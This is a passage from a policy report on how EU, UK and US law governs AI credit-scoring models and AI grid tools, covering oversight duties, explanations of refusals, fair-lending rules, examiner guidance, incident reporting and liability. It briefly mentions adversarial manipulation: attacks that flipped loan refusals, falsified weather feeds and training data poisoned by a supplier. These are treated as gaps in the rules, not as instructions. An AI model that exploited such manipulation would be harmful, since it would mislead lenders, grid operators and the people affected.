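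The developer must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The bank or utility must assign trained staff with the authority to intervene, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under the Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias, but the Act sets no minimum share of bad outputs they should catch, so a bank might satisfy the wording with a training course that makes little difference.

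The Act also sets no threshold for adequate security. In tests on BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model, attackers could turn 8.45% of refusals into approvals, and a bank can't look up whether that rate is acceptable. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would fill in such details, which was a main reason for postponing the duties.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, has until August 2028. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

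As adopted, the Act also exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore install a model shortly before the deadline and avoid the duties until it significantly changed the design. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and they could lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant change.

### When a score counts as a decision

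The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people in the EU some protection. Article 22 bars decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

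Under the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank draws strongly on it. The credit agency must then qualify for one of the article's exceptions and explain the logic of its scoring. The court did not say how strongly the bank must draw on the score, so it is unclear whether the score would count if the bank still approved one in five people with low scores.

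In 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation has to contain. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the agency must describe intelligibly how it used her data, and that a formula isn't enough. It suggested that the agency could show how different data would have changed the result. Such counterfactual explanations also make a model easier to copy. If the agency considers the details a trade secret, it has to give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see.

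New EU consumer credit rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, cover most loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, the applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review, even if an employee made the final decision.

The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows companies to make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people and offer human review. The stricter ban remains only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

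### Refusals and discrimination in the United States

A US lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused a loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the notice, called an adverse action notice, must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say the applicant's score was too low. If the lender used a credit bureau's data, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and explain how to get a free copy of the file and dispute errors.

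These duties apply however complicated the model is. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a reason counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of employment" without saying what length would have been enough. With gradient-boosted trees, two reasonable methods of estimating which inputs mattered most can produce different lists, and the law doesn't specify which method to use.

Federal rules on discrimination have changed much more. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, used to include an "effects test", known to lawyers as disparate impact. A lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its practice hurt one group more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that no less unequal method could meet as well. The test suited statistical models because they can produce unequal results without anyone intending them. In Alcarva's study,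 for example, reweighing the data removed much of the gap in approval rates with little loss of accuracy. Under the effects test, a lender that ignored such an alternative took a legal risk.

In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. According to *OCC pulls back on fair lending*, an article by the compliance company Warrant, OCC examiners no longer ask banks about disparate impact but still look for intentional discrimination. A year after the order, the CFPB removed the disparate impact standard, or "effects test", from Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, also changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but kept the adverse action notice requirement.

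The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits seek to overturn it. Fair-housing groups filed the first in May with two firms, BLDS and SolasAI. The firms help lenders find bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where a majority may well agree with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*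 (2026).

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under a different law, the Fair Housing Act. Bank Director's *AI, executive order raise new questions for fair lending compliance* notes that the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, but that plaintiffs have to identify the specific policy that caused the disparity. That could be difficult when the policy is a model with hundreds of decision trees. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

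### What bank examiners look for

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, issued new guidance on model risk management, the practices banks use to test, approve and monitor their models. It replaced guidance from 2011. It covers conventional machine learning, including most credit scoring models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance.

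The guidance also leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Such software can still cause harm, as Wells Fargo's fee calculation did.

The second document, which the OCC (2026) issued on 4 November 2026, deals mainly with what the first left out. It is a framework for the OCC's examiners on "super intelligence" (SI), a term that a presidential order had applied to AI in general. The term doesn't mean AI beyond human ability. The framework has 16 components in six groups: the purpose of a system, its risks, the controls on it, who oversees it, how the bank would recover from a failure, and the evidence that the controls work.

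A bank may grade each use of AI by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (close to what this report calls the delegation level) and the degree of human oversight, instead of by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

This is sensible, but a bank that looked mainly at transfer of agency could underrate the risk of a drafting tool, since leaving something out of a credit memo can lead an officer to approve a bad loan. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other relevant factors, including whether the bank can reverse and explain a decision.

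The law firm's summary also defines a human "in the loop" as one who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, and a human "on the loop" as one who monitors the system and can intervene in practice. Some of the ECB's banks used "in the loop" more loosely, in a way that would meet neither definition.

Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. The group's main complaint, reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), is that it doesn't address models that refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. Better Markets wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

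The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give reasons when they deny a loan, but applicants can't tell whether those reasons are the true ones. Audits would add a way to check, provided the auditor had access to the model.

Phillip Basil of Better Markets also criticised the framework as inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and said it omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible. Both criticisms have some basis. The OCC says banks needn't set a separate risk appetite for AI, but by Morrison Foerster's account a later component suggests that boards may set one. The same component mentions accountable executives, but only as something a bank may have. British rules are firmer, making named senior managers personally accountable for their part of a bank's business.

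The case for light rules starts from the harm that older methods do. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists fewer mistaken refusals and fewer loans to people who can't repay among the benefits of machine learning. If a rule delays a better model by a year, people whom only that model would have approved go without loans for that year. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, credits the April guidance with recognising the risk of not using models.

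Fixed costs are another reason. Suppose an independent audit costs $200,000. For a lender that makes 50,000 loans a year, that is $4 a loan. For one that makes 500, it is $400 a loan, almost half of an expected profit of $840. The smaller lender might keep its old scorecard or buy the same model as everyone else.

Both arguments are reasonable, but light rules on how banks build models are easier to defend when the rules on the models' results are strict. US regulators have relaxed both sets of rules within about a year.

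The OCC and the Federal Reserve have made AI part of every routine examination and ask about vendors and kill switches, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own suggested questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### What the grid standards leave out

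Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in 2005, after the 2003 blackout. NERC writes them, FERC approves them, and a violation can cost a utility more than $1 million a day. The cybersecurity standards cover who may access control systems, staff training, network boundaries, software updates, suppliers and recovery plans.

They apply to the high-voltage grid and mostly not to local networks, so they do little about home batteries and car chargers, which software already controls on its own. Even there, they focus on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect reliability within 15 minutes. An AI controller that disconnects customers in an emergency would clearly meet that test. A day-ahead demand forecast or a tool that reviews maintenance requests probably wouldn't, though either could contribute to a blackout the next day.

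The cybersecurity standards also do more to protect the computer a model runs on than to keep the model's output reliable. A utility could secure its server perfectly and still feed the model a false weather forecast without violating any of these standards. No standard specifically requires a utility to test a model against manipulated inputs, or states whether retraining counts as a software change that staff must record and test. Utilities must check that certain software comes from the real supplier and that nobody has altered it on the way, but a model that the supplier trained on poisoned data would pass that check.

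After FirstEnergy's alarm software failed in 2003, NERC adopted an operating standard requiring control rooms to have a monitor that tells operators when their alarm software fails. But an AI tool that keeps running and omits one important alarm might not count as having failed under this standard.

States can fill some of these gaps. New York's inventory order, for instance, covers forecasts as well as controllers.

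### Who has to report a failure

Most reporting duties depend on a break-in, an outage or a disrupted service. The main ones are as follows.

| Event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders compromise an important US grid control system | The utility, to an industry centre and CISA | One hour after identifying a reportable incident |
| Major US power outage | The utility, to the Department of Energy | One hour in the most serious cases |
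| Computer failure that seriously disrupts a US bank | The bank, to its federal regulator | 36 hours |
| Significant cyber incident at an EU electricity company | The company, to national authorities | 24 hours for a first warning |
| Serious incident involving high-risk AI in the EU, once the duties apply | Usually the developer, to a national regulator | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |

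If an attacker falsifies a weather feed, the utility might not file a cyber report, because the attacker never entered its systems. It would report only the outage, if there was one. In the EU, disruption to critical infrastructure counts as a serious AI incident only if it is "irreversible", and a grid that is running again after 12 hours may not qualify. An incident that causes death or serious damage to property would qualify.

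A US lender that discovers it has wrongly refused 500 people has no general duty to tell a regulator.

### An applicant refused by a vendor's model

Suppose a woman with a 10% risk of default applies for a $10,000 loan. The lender uses a vendor's model, which estimates her risk at 20%, and the software rejects her application. In the United States, her rights depend on why the model was wrong.

A loan applicant whose credit file contains someone else's missed payment can dispute it and may be able to sue the credit bureau for failing to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. If the violation was wilful, she can recover $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss, but she must still show some concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people had files that wrongly linked them to a list of suspected terrorists and criminals, and the Supreme Court let only the 1,853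 whose reports had gone to other companies recover damages for the false information. A refusal by a lender that had seen the false record would be a much clearer harm.

If the notice gave the wrong reasons, or the lender discriminated, she can sue the lender under ECOA for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, the law caps total punitive damages at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, so a class of 5,000 people would get at most $100 each in punitive damages.

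If the applicant's file was correct and the notice gave the real reasons for the refusal, but the model's prediction was wrong, she probably has no claim. Nobody has a right to a loan, and a bad prediction isn't illegal in itself. This may well be the most common kind of mistaken refusal.

The vendor is harder to hold liable than the lender. ECOA applies to anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, which might include a vendor whose score decides whether an applicant gets a loan, but courts have hardly tested this for AI vendors. They may look to employment law, where a federal judge ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a company whose software screened applicants for employers. If the vendor isn't directly liable, the lender pays and then tries to recover the money under their contract, which may cap what the vendor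 owes.

In the EU, the woman could demand an explanation from the vendor as well as the lender if the score largely determined the decision. She could also claim compensation under the GDPR, but she would have to show that a breach of the regulation caused her actual damage, such as extra interest on her loan. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

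### A blackout after a false forecast

Suppose an attacker alters a weather feed, so a utility's model forecasts too little demand and the system operator has too few power stations ready. The operator disconnects 200,000 households for a day, and each loses $100 worth of food.

The attacker has committed a crime but may be anonymous or abroad. The households would probably seek compensation from the utility or the system operator, but US law shields both from some claims. Utilities' terms of service often exclude liability for ordinary negligence, so customers have to prove something worse, such as gross negligence. Some system operators have even stronger protection. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, has sovereign immunity, which blocked lawsuits against it over the 2021 winter storm.

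Even gross negligence doesn't always make a utility liable to people hurt in a blackout. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs in his apartment building. Courts had already found the utility, Con Edison, grossly negligent. But New York's highest court ruled in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that he couldn't sue Con Edison, because his landlord was its customer for the power on the stairs. The court worried that if utilities were liable to everyone hurt in a blackout, their liability would have no limit.

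A household that got past these obstacles would still have to prove that the false forecast caused the outage, which requires logs the utility may not have kept. It would also have to show that the utility was careless. Comparing several weather services is cheap, so a utility that relied on only one might look careless. CISA's advice on AI is voluntary, but a lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful utility does. No widely reported court decision has settled how much protection against manipulated inputs the law requires.

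The utility could in turn sue the forecasting vendor. If their contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees ($500,000), the vendor would pay at most 2.5% of the households' $20 million loss.

A new EU product liability directive will make it easier to bring claims against software developers. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively hard to prove. A developer can't reduce its liability just because an attacker exploited a weakness in its product.

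The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not a business's lost sales. It also wouldn't help the refused loan applicant, whose loss is purely financial. Whether spoiled food counts as damage caused by a defective forecast is untested, because the operator's own decisions come between the forecast and the spoilage.

If a US utility has to compensate households, its customers, including those households, may pay part of the cost through their electricity bills. State regulators set the prices of many utilities and decide which expenses those prices may cover.
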